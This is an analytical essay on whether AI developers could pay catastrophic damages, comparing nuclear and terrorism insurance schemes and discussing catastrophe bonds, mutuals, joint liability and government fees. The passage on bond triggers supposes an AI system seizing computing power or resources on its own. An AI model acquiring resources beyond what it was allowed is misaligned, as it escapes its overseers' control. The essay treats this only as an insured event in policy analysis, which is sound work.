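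By late 2026 Anthropic could clearly pay a $20 billion liability from its own funds. On 30 June it had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to prospectus figures quoted in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Its share sale in November raised about $79.4 billion for the company itself, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO* (2026), and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports another $26 billion from a private sale at the same price. These sums come to about $237 billion, before fees and whatever Anthropic has earned or spent since June, so a $20 billion liability would take about a twelfth of the total.

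OpenAI's finances are harder to work out because it is still a private company. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that it raised $122 billion in March 2026 and received another $11 billion by 6 November. It expected to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). If investors have paid over all the March money, OpenAI would end the year with about $88 billion, plus whatever it had at the start. It could probably pay $20 billion out of that, but this is half the $40 billion in cash it expects to use up in 2027.

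Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could pay a large award out of current profits. The Financial Times reported quarterly operating losses of $13.5 billion at OpenAI and $567 million at Anthropic (cited in Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*).

xAI has become part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which raised $86 billion when it sold shares to the public in June 2026. That makes the group much richer than the startup Trout assessed. It may not help victims as much as it seems to, because if xAI is still a separate company within the group, a court would normally hold only xAI liable for its debts. The Chinese developer DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion in October 2026, which would not cover a $20 billion liability. For Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, Trout's answer almost certainly still holds.

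Trout used to treat the judgment-proof problem as the main reason developers take too little care. His test has persuaded him that other pressures, above all the race for customers, matter at least as much. He asks readers to imagine that the heads of OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of a major accident, and he doubts that they would behave much differently. This conclusion runs against the commercial interest of Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though he goes on to argue for compulsory cover on other grounds.

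The test seems sound for a liability of $20 billion. But Trout chose that amount because insurers could cover it, and an accident can cost any amount. The results change again at $200 billion, which Anthropic's cash would just cover but which would leave OpenAI more than $100 billion short.

### What victims could actually collect

Even Anthropic's $237 billion would not all go to victims, because the company has promised large sums to others. According to the Wall Street Journal figures that thezvi quotes, it owes about $450 billion over the next seven to ten years under cloud computing agreements, most of which it cannot cancel. These include $111 billion for Google and $110 billion for Amazon, which Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the computers.

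Suppose Anthropic owed victims $200 billion, went bankrupt, and its cloud suppliers claimed the full $450 billion. If a court ranked the two groups equally and the company had $237 billion to distribute, each group would receive about 36 cents on the dollar, giving victims about $73 billion. This is a pessimistic case, since the suppliers could rent the computers to someone else and a court would reduce their claims accordingly. If they recovered two-thirds of their money that way, the victims' share would rise to about $135 billion.

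OpenAI presents a different difficulty, because it rents its computers and would have little to sell once its cash was gone. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the company had no debt and had spent only $46 million in a quarter on equipment and other long-lasting assets. The lack of debt is good for victims, because they would not have to compete with lenders. But OpenAI's most valuable assets are its models and the knowledge of its staff. Trout notes that such assets often lose much of their value when a company fails, and that employees in California can leave for a competitor at any time because the state does not enforce noncompete agreements.

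These companies' market value, the measure newspapers usually use, is far higher than any of the sums above, but it belongs to the shareholders, who do not have to pay the companies' debts. At the offer price, Anthropic's existing shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including the shares that employees and others have a right to receive. To draw on that value after a disaster, Anthropic would have to sell new shares, and buyers would set the price knowing what had happened.

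Suppose a company worth $1.1 trillion has no cash and causes an accident for which it owes $200 billion. If the accident halves the value of its business to $550 billion, it can still raise the money by selling new investors about 36% of the company. If the accident instead cuts that value to $110 billion, even the whole company is worth less than $200 billion, so nobody will invest the money to pay the victims. The company is then judgment-proof, although it was worth more than five times its liability the day before the accident.

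An AI disaster could easily cause a fall of that kind. A developer's market value depends on what investors expect it to earn over many years, and a disaster could drive away customers, bring further lawsuits and lead governments to shut the system down. The disaster would probably hurt other developers too, so the investors who might have rescued the company would be losing money at the same time.

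Anthropic's value has swung widely even without a disaster. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that in early October 2026 investors thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion. By November, after a company briefing and a fall in technology shares, some were considering $1.1 trillion. When trading began on 19 November, the value briefly passed $2 trillion, then fell back the same day. OpenAI had wanted to raise at least $30 billion in its autumn round, but cut the target to between $15 billion and $20 billion as investors grew more worried about spending on AI. A developer that needed $200 billion to compensate victims would have to raise about ten times as much, just after a disaster.

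### From deaths to dollars

If a court awarded $10 million for each death, Weil's $10 billion policy would pay for 1,000 deaths and the largest specialist AI policy would pay for five. Anthropic's $237 billion would pay for nearly 24,000, if victims could collect all of it and there were no injuries or property damage to pay for as well. Real awards vary widely, but American regulators use values somewhat above $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

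Legislators have set a much lower threshold for catastrophe than this. In California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, the category of major incidents covers those that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, according to Schwarcz and Wolff in a post for the Institute for Law & AI. The 2025 version of New York's RAISE bill, which the legislature later revised, defined a "critical harm" as one that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or causes at least $1 billion in damage.

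Fifty deaths at $10 million each come to $500 million, so a catastrophe as California defines it starts at between $500 million and $1 billion in losses. Even the lower figure exceeds OpenAI's reported AI cover, and $1 billion is 20 times the largest specialist limit but less than half of one per cent of what Anthropic has. An accident just above California's threshold could bankrupt a small developer and leave its victims unpaid, while a rich developer could pay for it without any insurance. Lawmakers set the threshold to decide which risks developers must report and guard against, and it is of little help in finding the size of loss at which damages stop working.

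Developers may also run up very large liabilities without any single catastrophe. Insurers that specialise in AI told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest companies' potential liabilities already ran to tens of billions of dollars, and possibly hundreds. These insurers have an interest in a high figure, and the newspaper's report does not show how they arrived at it. The potential claims include copyright, harmful advice from chatbots and break-ins by AI agents. A developer that had to settle many of them would have less money left for the victims of a disaster.

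The closest recent comparison for the largest losses is a pandemic. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and points out that someone might use AI to release a worse virus. The figure matches one that the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers published in 2020, which included lost output as well as deaths and lasting illness. A developer would owe less in damages for such a pandemic than it cost society, because courts do not usually compensate everyone who loses income through somebody else's accident.

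The damages would still be far too large to pay. If courts awarded only a tenth of the $16 trillion, that would be $1.6 trillion, about seven times Anthropic's funds and well above the surplus of all American property and casualty insurers. In Weil's example of a system that kills a million people, damages for the deaths alone would come to $10 trillion, at $10 million each.

The table lists the main figures in order of size within each group. The last column divides each amount by $10 million. For the $1 billion of damage in California's law and the cost of COVID-19, the result gives only a sense of scale, because those amounts are partly or wholly for other kinds of harm.

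| | Amount | Date of figure | Equivalent in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cover** | | | |
| Largest specialist AI policy | $50 million | 2026 | 5 |
| OpenAI's reported AI cover (disputed) | Up to $300 million | October 2025 | 30 |
| Largest policies in any industry, as Weil told AXRP | About $10 billion | April 2024 | 1,000 |
| Trout's upper bound for any company | $20 billion | 2025 | 2,000 |
| **Funds** | | | |
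| OpenAI's cash (rough estimate, excluding its cash in January) | About $88 billion | End of 2026 | 8,800 |
| Anthropic's cash and investments, with its share sales | About $237 billion | June and November 2026 | 23,700 |
| Surplus of all US property and casualty insurers | About $1.1 trillion | 2023 | 110,000 |
| **Losses** | | | |
| Damage that makes an incident major under California's law | More than $1 billion | 2025 | 100 |
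| One million deaths | $10 trillion | Weil's example, April 2024 | 1,000,000 |
| Cost of COVID-19 to the United States | $16 trillion | 2020 | 1,600,000 |

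## How nuclear power and terrorism insurance set their ceilings

Congress passed laws on nuclear power and terrorism because private insurers would not cover enough of these catastrophic risks. In 1957 insurers would sell a nuclear power company only $60 million of liability cover, and most electricity companies refused to build reactors without more protection. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism. In both cases Congress left the first part of the loss to private insurers and made somebody else responsible for the next part.

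### The tiers of nuclear cover

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 governs claims by members of the public after a nuclear accident. Victims can claim from the reactor's operator even if a supplier was at fault, because the operator's cover protects the suppliers too. After a severe release of radiation, they do not have to prove that anyone was careless, only their injury or damage, its cost, and that the radioactive material caused it (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, *The Price-Anderson Act*, draft report for the nuclear regulator, 2021). Since the Act covers these claims, every other American property and liability policy excludes them.

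The first tier is ordinary insurance. Operators of large reactors must have $500 million of cover for each site, which they buy from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance and reinsurance companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average 2025 premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million. The $500 million has to last the lifetime of the policy, according to American Nuclear Insurers, so a payment for one accident leaves less for the next.

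Reactor operators fund the second tier. Suppose an accident does $3.5 billion of damage to the public. The insurers pay the first $500 million, and the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme pay the remaining $3 billion, about $32 million per reactor. Each reactor's share can rise to $158 million, so the tier can provide up to about $15 billion. Operators owe these payments, called retrospective premiums, only after an accident. The $15 billion is therefore not set aside in advance, although the Commission describes the tier as containing it.

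If the damage exceeds both tiers, operators can owe a surcharge of up to 5% on their retrospective premiums. This brings the total to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). No operator has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so the industry would need more than six years to pay its $15 billion.

The yearly limit keeps one company's accident from bankrupting the others. Arceneaux and colleagues examined the accounts of selected operators and concluded that they could afford $20 million to $50 million a year per reactor. Above $50 million, smaller companies and companies with several reactors might be unable to pay. The current limit is near the bottom of that range.

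Operators owe nothing above $16.3 billion. Congress promised in 1975 to take whatever action it thought necessary after a disaster that exceeded the operators' limit, and in 1988 it declared "full and prompt compensation" to be its goal, but it did not specify in the Act where the money would come from.

### How the nuclear ceiling rose

In 1957 the federal government promised to pay up to $500 million for a nuclear accident beyond the $60 million that private insurers covered, and the Price-Anderson Act capped liability at the total of $560 million. From 1965 the government's share fell by a dollar for every extra dollar that insurers offered. In 1975 Congress added retrospective premiums, which reactor operators would pay after an accident, of up to $5 million per reactor. When the regulator licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, private insurance and retrospective premiums together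 reached $560 million, and the government's share fell to zero.

| | 1957 | November 1982 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $60 million | $160 million | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | None | $400 million (80 reactors at $5 million) | $15 billion (95 reactors at $158 million) |
| Federal government | $500 million | None | None |
| Cap on liability | $560 million | $560 million | $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with the surcharge |

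The cap then began to rise with each new reactor. Most of the later growth came because Congress raised the maximum payment per reactor to $63 million in 1988 and $95.8 million in 2005, and linked it to inflation.

The first tier shows the market's ceiling unusually clearly, because the law requires operators to buy as much cover as private insurers will sell on reasonable terms. In June 2016 American Nuclear Insurers told the regulator that it would raise its limit from $375 million to $450 million in January 2017, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Increase in the Maximum Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance*. The regulator changed its rule to match. The insurers raised the limit again, to $500 million, in January 2024.

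After inflation, though, the first tier has not grown. The original $60 million was worth roughly $540 million in 2019 prices, and the limit that year was $450 million. Over that period the insurers made money, learned to inspect reactors, and began to pass less of the risk to reinsurers, and the law required operators to buy all the cover they offered. Trout takes the insurers' willingness to keep more of the risk as a sign of growing confidence, but they still did not offer much more cover in real terms. Nearly all the growth in total cover came from requiring other operators to pay.

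### What the payments and the cap have done

The scheme's largest test was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers then had $140 million available. When the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, adjusters gave families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they did not spend. Families returned several thousand dollars in all. The insurers also paid lost wages to more than 600 people and families, and later settled a class action over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

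The insurers paid about $71 million in total, which Arceneaux and colleagues divide into $42 million for claimants and $29 million for expenses. This was about half of the first tier, so no operator had to pay a retrospective premium, and none has had to since.

Three Mile Island shows that the scheme can pay modest claims quickly, but it is weak evidence of how the scheme would handle a disaster on the scale of the one at Fukushima, Japan, in 2011. Damage to the public there exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Three reactors released radiation, and a similar accident in the United States would raise the cap to $47.8 billion because operators would owe a separate set of retrospective premiums for each reactor. That would still cover only about half of the damage. Operators' own studies of the worst accidents at American plants put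 the off-site economic cost at between $6 billion and $57 billion, so the most expensive would also exceed the ordinary cap.

The cap keeps operators from owing more than the tiers cover. But the tiers weaken deterrence even for damage well below the cap. If a company's only reactor causes $16 billion of damage, the company pays about $163 million, or about 1%, which is the same amount that every other company with one reactor pays.

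Operators have other reasons to be careful. A meltdown destroys the operator's own reactor, and the cleanup at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what the liability insurers paid. The insurers inspect reactors and add surcharges for those they consider more dangerous. Operators also monitor each other through an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) describes how the institute once prompted a company to dismiss its chief executive by telling the board and the regulator about warnings the company had ignored.

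A liability cap resembles Weil's insurability threshold, since both set an amount above which the law no longer relies on ordinary damages. But an operator pays nothing for harm above the cap, whereas Weil wants a developer to pay punitive damages for having risked harm above the threshold. Price-Anderson even forbids punitive damages in some cases, though district courts have disagreed about whether the ban applies when no government money is at stake.

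### Terrorism insurance after 2001

Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars without changing this practice. The September 2001 attacks caused about $80 billion in damage, of which insurers bore $32.5 billion, more than for any previous event. The losses left insurers with less capital, and they could not tell how soon another attack would come.

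Many insurers excluded terrorism from new policies, and others charged far more for less cover. Trout reports that O'Hare airport in Chicago paid over 275 times as much per dollar of cover as before. According to Trout and colleagues, the market's collapse halted construction and grounded aviation. The insurers' withdrawal therefore also hurt businesses that had not been attacked.

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002. The Act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers, and in return the Treasury pays part of the claims after a large attack. Congress has extended the programme several times, most recently in 2019, when it set the expiry date given below.

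| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Certification | The Treasury secretary must certify the attack as an act of terrorism |
| Trigger | The government pays only if insured losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million in a year |
| Insurer's deductible | 20% of the insurer's premiums from the previous year, in the kinds of insurance the programme covers |
| Federal share | 80% of the insurer's losses above its deductible |
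| Annual cap | Neither the government nor insurers that have met their deductibles pay for insured losses above $100 billion |
| Recoupment | The Treasury recovers some or all of its payments through surcharges on commercial policies |
| Expiry | 31 December 2027 |

Suppose an insurer collected $5 billion in the relevant premiums last year and owes $3 billion after an attack that meets the trigger. Its deductible is $1 billion. It also pays 20% of the remaining $2 billion, or $400 million, so it bears $1.4 billion and the government pays $1.6 billion.

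The government charges nothing for this protection in advance. Each year, the Treasury calculates how much of a loss the industry should bear, based on insurers' average deductibles over the previous three years. Suppose that amount is $50 billion and an attack causes $50 billion of insured losses, of which insurers pay $26 billion and the government $24 billion. Because insurers have paid $24 billion less than the industry's share, the Treasury must collect 140% of that difference, or $33.6 billion, from businesses that buy insurance. It can choose whether to recover what it pays for losses above the industry's share.

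The private share has grown, as it did for nuclear power. In 2003 the deductible was 7% of premiums and the government paid 90% of losses above it. But the $100 billion cap has stayed the same since 2002, and inflation has reduced its value by more than 40%. Congress chose a round number, about three times the insured loss from the 2001 attacks, whereas the first nuclear tier tracks how much cover insurers offer. The programme paid no claims in its first 20 years, so nobody knows how well its terms would work.

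Most insurance cover for AI risk in 2026 is silent, meaning that policies neither explicitly include nor exclude the risk, as was the case for terrorism before the attacks. Trout and colleagues fear that insurers could withdraw this cover, as they withdrew terrorism cover after the attacks. They estimate that an AI catastrophe causing about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers made it worse by suddenly cancelling cover.

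### Cyberattacks and pandemics

Cyber insurers have coped with large losses without a government programme. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread through companies around the world and cost insurers about $3 billion, and the WannaCry attack cost them another $60 million. American cyber insurers still paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims that year, a smaller share than in the years before. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused insured losses of $400 million to $1.5 billion, and early reports suggested that premiums barely moved.

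This is partly evidence of good pricing, but Trout adds that cyber insurers also exclude many catastrophic losses or set low limits for them. The worst attacks researchers have imagined would cost far more than any real one. One scenario Trout cites would cost the American economy $1.1 trillion over five years. An insurance market can be profitable and stable because it leaves the largest risks with its customers, so a developer that can buy cover for ordinary AI accidents may still be unable to insure against a catastrophe.

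Life insurers had planned for a pandemic, partly because European capital rules required it, and they came through COVID-19 fairly well. Insurers that covered business interruption had not foreseen months of lockdowns, and many thought their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled that they did not.

Trout concludes that insurers price a risk competently once they have recognised it, even with little data, and do badly with risks they have not thought of. The interruption policies also show that a market ceiling depends on policy wording. An insurer may have sold a great deal of cover for an event without realising it, and a customer may wrongly believe it is covered. A court that relied on a developer's policies to set the insurability threshold would have to read the exclusions as well as the limits.

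### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Retrospective premiums work for nuclear power because there are many reactors. If there were only five contributors, each paying $158 million, the second tier would hold $790 million instead of $15 billion. Five AI developers could raise $15 billion by paying $3 billion each, which the richest could easily afford. But the nuclear scheme also depends on the other operators still selling electricity after an accident, and AI developers might all lose customers at once.

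Reactors also change slowly. An operator runs the same one for decades, and most of it will be the same after five years. The insurers' 2016 increase took six and a half months from announcement to effect, while the regulator changed its rule. The delay hardly mattered because reactors changed little in that time. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every four months, as Trout and colleagues report, that length would roughly triple over the same period.

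Even the nuclear rules fit some new reactor designs poorly. Reactors below 100 megawatts do not have to join the second tier. NuScale has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors, or 462 megawatts in total. Under the rules that the Congressional Research Service described in 2025, a single policy of no more than $74 million would cover the whole plant. A plant with six 120-megawatt reactors would need the full $500 million of cover and owe retrospective premiums as if it were one large reactor. Doane (2021) acknowledged in *United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2021 Report to Congress on the Price-Anderson* that this difference might be unfair, but thought the regulator could correct it without a new law. A rule that tied AI developers' cover to model size would have the same problem, because a developer could run many small models together.

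A reactor accident also does most of its harm nearby, and insurers know who lives there. For some smaller reactors, the regulator sets the required cover with a formula that counts people roughly in inverse proportion to the square of their distance from the site, so someone 10 miles away counts for about a hundredth as much as someone one mile away. Such a formula wouldn't work for an AI model, because its customers can be exposed to the same fault at the same time wherever they are.

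The worldwide use of AI models also limits what a national cap can achieve. A German court would not have to apply an American cap to harm that an American model caused in Germany. Countries with nuclear industries have signed treaties to coordinate their liability laws, although most of the damage from a reactor usually falls in one country. AI developers would need such treaties more, but nobody has negotiated any.

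The terrorism programme also differs in that the owner of an office tower does not cause the attack that destroys it, so paying part of the owner's loss has only a limited effect on how often attacks happen. An AI developer, however, can make an accident more or less likely. If the government charged nothing in advance and paid 80% of the losses of an AI developer's insurer above a deductible, the insurer would have less incentive to check the developer's safeguards. Surcharges on all commercial policies after an accident would not restore that incentive, because careful companies would pay them too.

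### Whether a cap is a subsidy

Critics of Price-Anderson regard the cap as a subsidy because operators do not have to insure against or pay the full cost of the worst accidents, leaving victims or taxpayers to bear the rest. The Congressional Research Service also reports the defenders' argument that the Act guarantees victims money that ordinary lawsuits might not provide, or might provide much later, and that it has cost taxpayers little so far. *Long-term Extension of Price-Anderson Needed to Advance Clean Energy Tech*, from the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, adds that investors need certainty about liability.

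A rough calculation gives an idea of the subsidy's size. Arceneaux and colleagues put the chance of an accident that damages a reactor core at 5% over ten years, or about 0.5% a year, apparently for all American reactors together. If every such accident did $57 billion of damage, the highest figure in the operators' studies, about $40 billion would lie above the cap. The expected cost to others would then be about $200 million a year, or $2 million per reactor, nearly twice the premium for a site with one reactor. This estimate is probably too high for core-damage accidents, because most would do far less damage, as Three Mile Island did. Allowing for a disaster as large as Fukushima would raise it.

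Part of the subsidy that critics see in the cap would exist without it, because removing the cap would not make operators able to pay. A power company with $10 billion of assets cannot pay $57 billion whatever the law says. The low past cost to taxpayers does not rebut the critics, since no accident has yet exceeded even the first tier. The older federal layer was harder to defend. Trout points out that the government based its fees for that protection on a reactor's maximum power output, so an operator that ran its reactor more safely paid no less.

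Trout's proposal for AI combines a cap with strict liability and compulsory insurance. He argues that developers' liability is already limited to what they can pay, and that a cap set well above that amount, with insurance up to the cap, would make them pay for more of the risk than they do now. Without a cap, he says, premiums would be prohibitive. He also doubts that a cap much above about $200 billion would lead developers to take more care, and thinks they would more likely scale back their activity.

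Less AI activity may be the right result, since strict liability is meant to discourage activities that do society more harm than good. Trout replies that AI may bring large benefits to people who do not pay for them, which would justify keeping premiums affordable. But this is a reason to subsidise AI, so Trout partly concedes the critics' point.

The $200 billion figure is also out of date. In 2024 it was far more than Anthropic or OpenAI could have paid. By late 2026 Anthropic's $237 billion exceeded it, so for a company that rich the cap might reduce what victims could collect. Trout's own condition is that the cap be well above what developers can pay. To meet it, the cap would have to be much higher, and no insurer could cover that amount.

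The original argument for Price-Anderson is weaker for AI too. Reactor builders told Congress they would stay out of the industry without a limit on their liability, and the government wanted them to enter it. AI developers have raised hundreds of billions of dollars without one. A limit is easiest to justify as part of a bargain in which developers accept strict liability and compulsory insurance, and victims give up claims they would probably never have collected on.

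## Pools, catastrophe bonds and government cover for AI

Insurers will not sell enough cover for a catastrophic AI accident, so scholars have proposed ways to raise money from investors, rival developers and governments. Some proposals would collect it before an accident and others afterwards, when the companies that owe it may have lost much of their money.

### Catastrophe bonds

An insurer can protect itself against hurricane losses by selling a catastrophe bond. Investors lend it money, and if the hurricane comes they do not get it back. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), an essay by Reti and Weil, proposes similar bonds for AI developers. The developer would sponsor the bond by setting up a separate legal entity to hold the investors' money in safe assets, so the money would still be there if the developer went bankrupt. The developer would pay the investors a yearly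 coupon, much like an insurance premium. If a defined catastrophe happened, the entity would release some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors would lose it.

Reti and Weil guess that investors in an AI catastrophe bond would lose an average of 2% of their money a year. Buyers of catastrophe bonds have usually wanted enough interest to cover the expected loss, plus another two to five times that amount for taking the risk, and more when the risk was new or hard to model. For AI, Reti and Weil assume an extra four to six times. The coupon, which is the interest the bond pays, would then be 10% to 14% a year, made up of 2% for the expected loss and 8% to 12% for taking the risk.

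For a $10 billion policy with a 1% risk of a total loss, the same formula gives a price of $500 million to $700 million a year. The insurer with no other business had to charge $1.09 billion. Bond investors can ask for less because a large fund can put a small share of its money into each of many unrelated risks.

Reti and Weil suppose that five developers would at first each pay about $10 million a year for cover through catastrophe bonds. If a year's cover cost 10% to 14% of its amount, those payments would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years if regulators required the bonds or investors came to trust them. At $10 million per death, $500 million would compensate for 50 deaths and $5 billion for 500. If the five developers shared the cover, one developer's accident could use it up for all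 of them.

This estimate is based on what developers might spend and gives little indication of how much investors would supply. A developer as rich as Anthropic could pay $700 million a year, or 14% on $5 billion, if the law required it. Cyber insurance gives a better idea of supply, and it is discouraging. Trout and colleagues report that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover. The bonds are expensive because investors must put up the whole limit in advance, whereas an insurer can promise cover worth many times its capital.

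AI bonds would also be less attractive to investors than hurricane bonds. Hurricanes rarely affect the stock market, but an AI disaster would probably bring down the shares of AI companies, so investors would lose money on the bonds and the shares together. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. That would protect an individual fund, but only by shifting the loss to whoever took the other side of the bet.

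### Deciding when the bond pays

A hurricane bond can pay out when the wind reaches a certain speed. Choosing a trigger for an AI disaster bond is much harder, and Reti and Weil discuss three kinds.

A bond could pay out when a court awards damages. This would match the payment closely to the harm, but it would be slow. The last lawsuit over Three Mile Island ended 24 years after the accident, and few investors would leave their money in a bond for that long.

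A catastrophe bond with a parametric trigger pays out when a quickly measurable event occurs, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a certain amount of resources on its own. The event may not match the harm, a problem insurers call basis risk. Investors could lose their money because a system seized a great deal of computing power, even if it hurt nobody. The bond would also pay victims nothing if a system helped a terrorist make a pathogen without seizing any resources.

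An index trigger would release the money when AI losses across the industry passed a set total. This would remove the need to prove which developer was responsible, but someone would still have to decide which losses AI had caused. It would also weaken developers' incentive to be careful, because they would share the cost of each other's failures.

Reti and Weil think combining a technical trigger with a court ruling may work best at first. A technical failure would move investors' money into escrow, and a court would later confirm that the developer was liable. Investors couldn't withdraw the money during the lawsuit, but victims would still have to wait. The contract would also have to send the money directly to victims, because if it went to a bankrupt developer, the developer's cloud suppliers could claim a share.

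Reti and Weil would reward careful developers by tying a surcharge on the bond's coupon to an independent score of each developer's safety practices. Groups that already test AI models for dangerous abilities could supply some of the evidence for the score. Trout and colleagues are more doubtful, because developers know far more about their systems than investors do. Somebody would have to assess the risk before anyone could sell a bond, so the bonds could not replace audits and safety standards.

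Reti and Weil argue that even a failed bond sale would be informative, since it might mean that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But it might also mean that investors didn't understand the trigger, and an outsider would struggle to tell which explanation was right.

### A mutual owned by the developers

Trout proposes that the leading developers insure each other through a mutual. He does not expect ordinary insurers to sell enough cover, even if the law required developers to buy it. Based on conversations with insurers, he thinks a few might offer a developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million.

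His proposed law would apply only to the few developers with the most advanced models. Each would need cover of about $2 billion or more for specific catastrophic risks, and the policy could not exclude attacks with biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. At 6% to 10% of the limit, the premium would be at least $120 million to $200 million a year, and probably more, since no insurer has quoted a price for so large a policy. The law would not let a developer use a captive insurer that covered nobody else, because the developer would still be paying for losses with its own money.

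If the developers failed to set up a mutual, the government would force insurers to form a joint underwriting association, a pool that shares a risk its members would not take alone. Trout expects this threat to encourage developers to set up the mutual. It should cost them less than the association would, because a mutual returns its surplus to its members.

He thinks a mutual would monitor developers better than ordinary insurers do. Its customers are also its owners, so they all lose money when one of them has an accident, and each has a reason to press the others to be careful. They also build similar systems, so they know what to look for, and a developer would find it harder to hide a weakness from them. Developers could lend the mutual their engineers, as nuclear companies have done.

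A mutual would also face little competition. An ordinary insurer that pays for safety research may make its customers safer and then lose them to a competitor that offers a lower price. A mutual that covered the whole industry would keep the benefit, and Trout cites evidence that insurers with a monopoly spend more on preventing losses.

Evidence from other industries partly supports him. Nearly all the best-known cases of insurers making their customers safer involve mutuals. Studies of pollution insurance also suggest that cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies more careless, while cover for disasters such as oil spills made them more careful.

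But it is hard to tell how much of this success comes from mutual ownership. American Nuclear Insurers, which is investor-owned, also inspects reactors and employs nuclear engineers. It specialises in one industry and has a monopoly on some legally required cover, which may matter as much as who owns it. The nuclear industry's mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, mainly covers damage to its members' plants, so it is weak evidence of how a mutual would handle harm to the public.

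Trout also points out that a mutual could make things worse under negligence, where courts often judge a company's care by the usual practice in its industry. A mutual that insured every leading developer could save money by keeping that practice undemanding, because a higher standard would make more of its members liable. He prefers strict liability partly for this reason.

Monitoring is probably the best argument for a mutual, because a mutual would add little money for paying claims. If five developers contributed equally, each would have to put in $400 million to pay one $2 billion claim, and the same again before the mutual could pay another. Trout and colleagues expect the mutual to work with ordinary insurers and reinsurers, but not to get most of its capacity from them. Members could pledge more than they pay in upfront. Five pledges of $20 billion would total $100 billion, but the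 developers might have to raise the money just as an AI disaster was driving away their customers and investors.

### Making other developers pay

Friedman proposes a legal rule he calls shared residual liability. If a developer caused a disaster and could not pay for all the damage, the other leading developers would together owe the rest, whether or not they had agreed to. He models the rule on the state guaranty associations, through which American insurers pay the claims of a failed insurer.

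Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $300 billion of damage and can pay only $100 billion. Five other developers would have to pay the remaining $200 billion, or $40 billion each if they shared it equally. The risk therefore costs each of them an average of $400 million a year. A safeguard that halved the chance of the accident would save each of the five $200 million a year, so any one of them would gain by paying $100 million a year for it.

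The developer that creates the risk has no more reason to be careful than before, because it still cannot lose more than $100 billion. Any extra care depends on what the other five can persuade it to do. Friedman suggests that developers might share safety techniques or form a mutual, as many of the largest American law firms have done despite competing with each other. But to monitor one another well, developers would need to see each other's unreleased models, which they have strong commercial reasons to keep secret.

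Each developer's share of the bill would depend on how much risk it posed. Friedman suggests estimating this with a formula that includes computing power and revenue from AI, much as the agency that insures American bank deposits uses financial measures to set banks' contributions. The formula would also need some measure of safety, because otherwise two developers with the same computing power and AI revenue would owe the same amount even if one was far more careful.

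Joint liability could raise a great deal of money, but there are too few leading developers for it to pay for the worst disasters. Ten developers with $200 billion each could pay $2 trillion between them, a fifth of the $10 trillion in damages for a million deaths. The industry probably has fewer than ten developers that rich.

A pool would help victims of a small developer much more than victims of a large one. If a company with $5 billion caused $100 billion of damage, its richer rivals could pay the other $95 billion. But without a yearly limit on each developer's payments, like the one for nuclear operators, a large enough bill could bankrupt several developers that had done nothing wrong.

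### A government fee set by a survey

Trout proposed in 2024 that the government take on the liability for uninsurable disasters and charge developers for it in advance. Any developer that trained a model with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to join the programme and pay a fee for each training run, based on its risk. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion and a training run had a 0.1% chance of causing it, the expected harm, and so the natural fee, would be $1 billion.

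A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do. It would estimate the probabilities by surveying experts, including the developers, every year or so. To discourage careless or self-serving answers, Trout would pay the experts according to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the other experts will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the experts predicted.

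Suppose the agency asks the experts whether the risk is above 0.1%. On average they predict that 20% of them will say yes, but 30% do. Each yes scores the logarithm of 30/20, or about 0.41. Each no scores the logarithm of 70/80, or about −0.13, because fewer experts said no than the group had predicted.

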